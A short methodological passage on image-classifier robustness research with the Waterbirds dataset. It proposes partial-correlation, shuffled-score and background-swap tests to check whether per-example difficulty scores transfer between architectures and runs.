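One way to check is to measure each image's difficulty in networks trained on a version of Waterbirds with random backgrounds, then remove that part from the correlation. If the scores from two architectures correlate at 0.45 with each other and at 0.6 with this difficulty, the correlation that remains is

$$\frac{0.45-0.6^2}{1-0.6^2}\approx 0.14.$$

The difficulty measure would have to be an average over many runs, since a noisy one would remove too little.

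To test whether scores can be reused, one would train architecture $B$ with scores from $A$, with its own scores, and with scores from $A$ shuffled within each class and group. If the shuffled scores worked equally well, the method would depend only on the groups, and high worst-group accuracy would not show whether the ranking transfers from $A$ to $B$.

Background swaps could show whether a difference in scores between two runs of the same architecture is noise or a real difference in reliance on the background. The test would swap each image's background at the checkpoint where the score was computed and record how much the image's logit changes in each run. If scores from the first run correlate at 0.5 with the logit changes in that run but only at 0.3 with those in the second, they capture something specific to the first network. If both correlations are 0.3, the scores capture only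 what the two runs have in common, and averaging over more runs should improve them.
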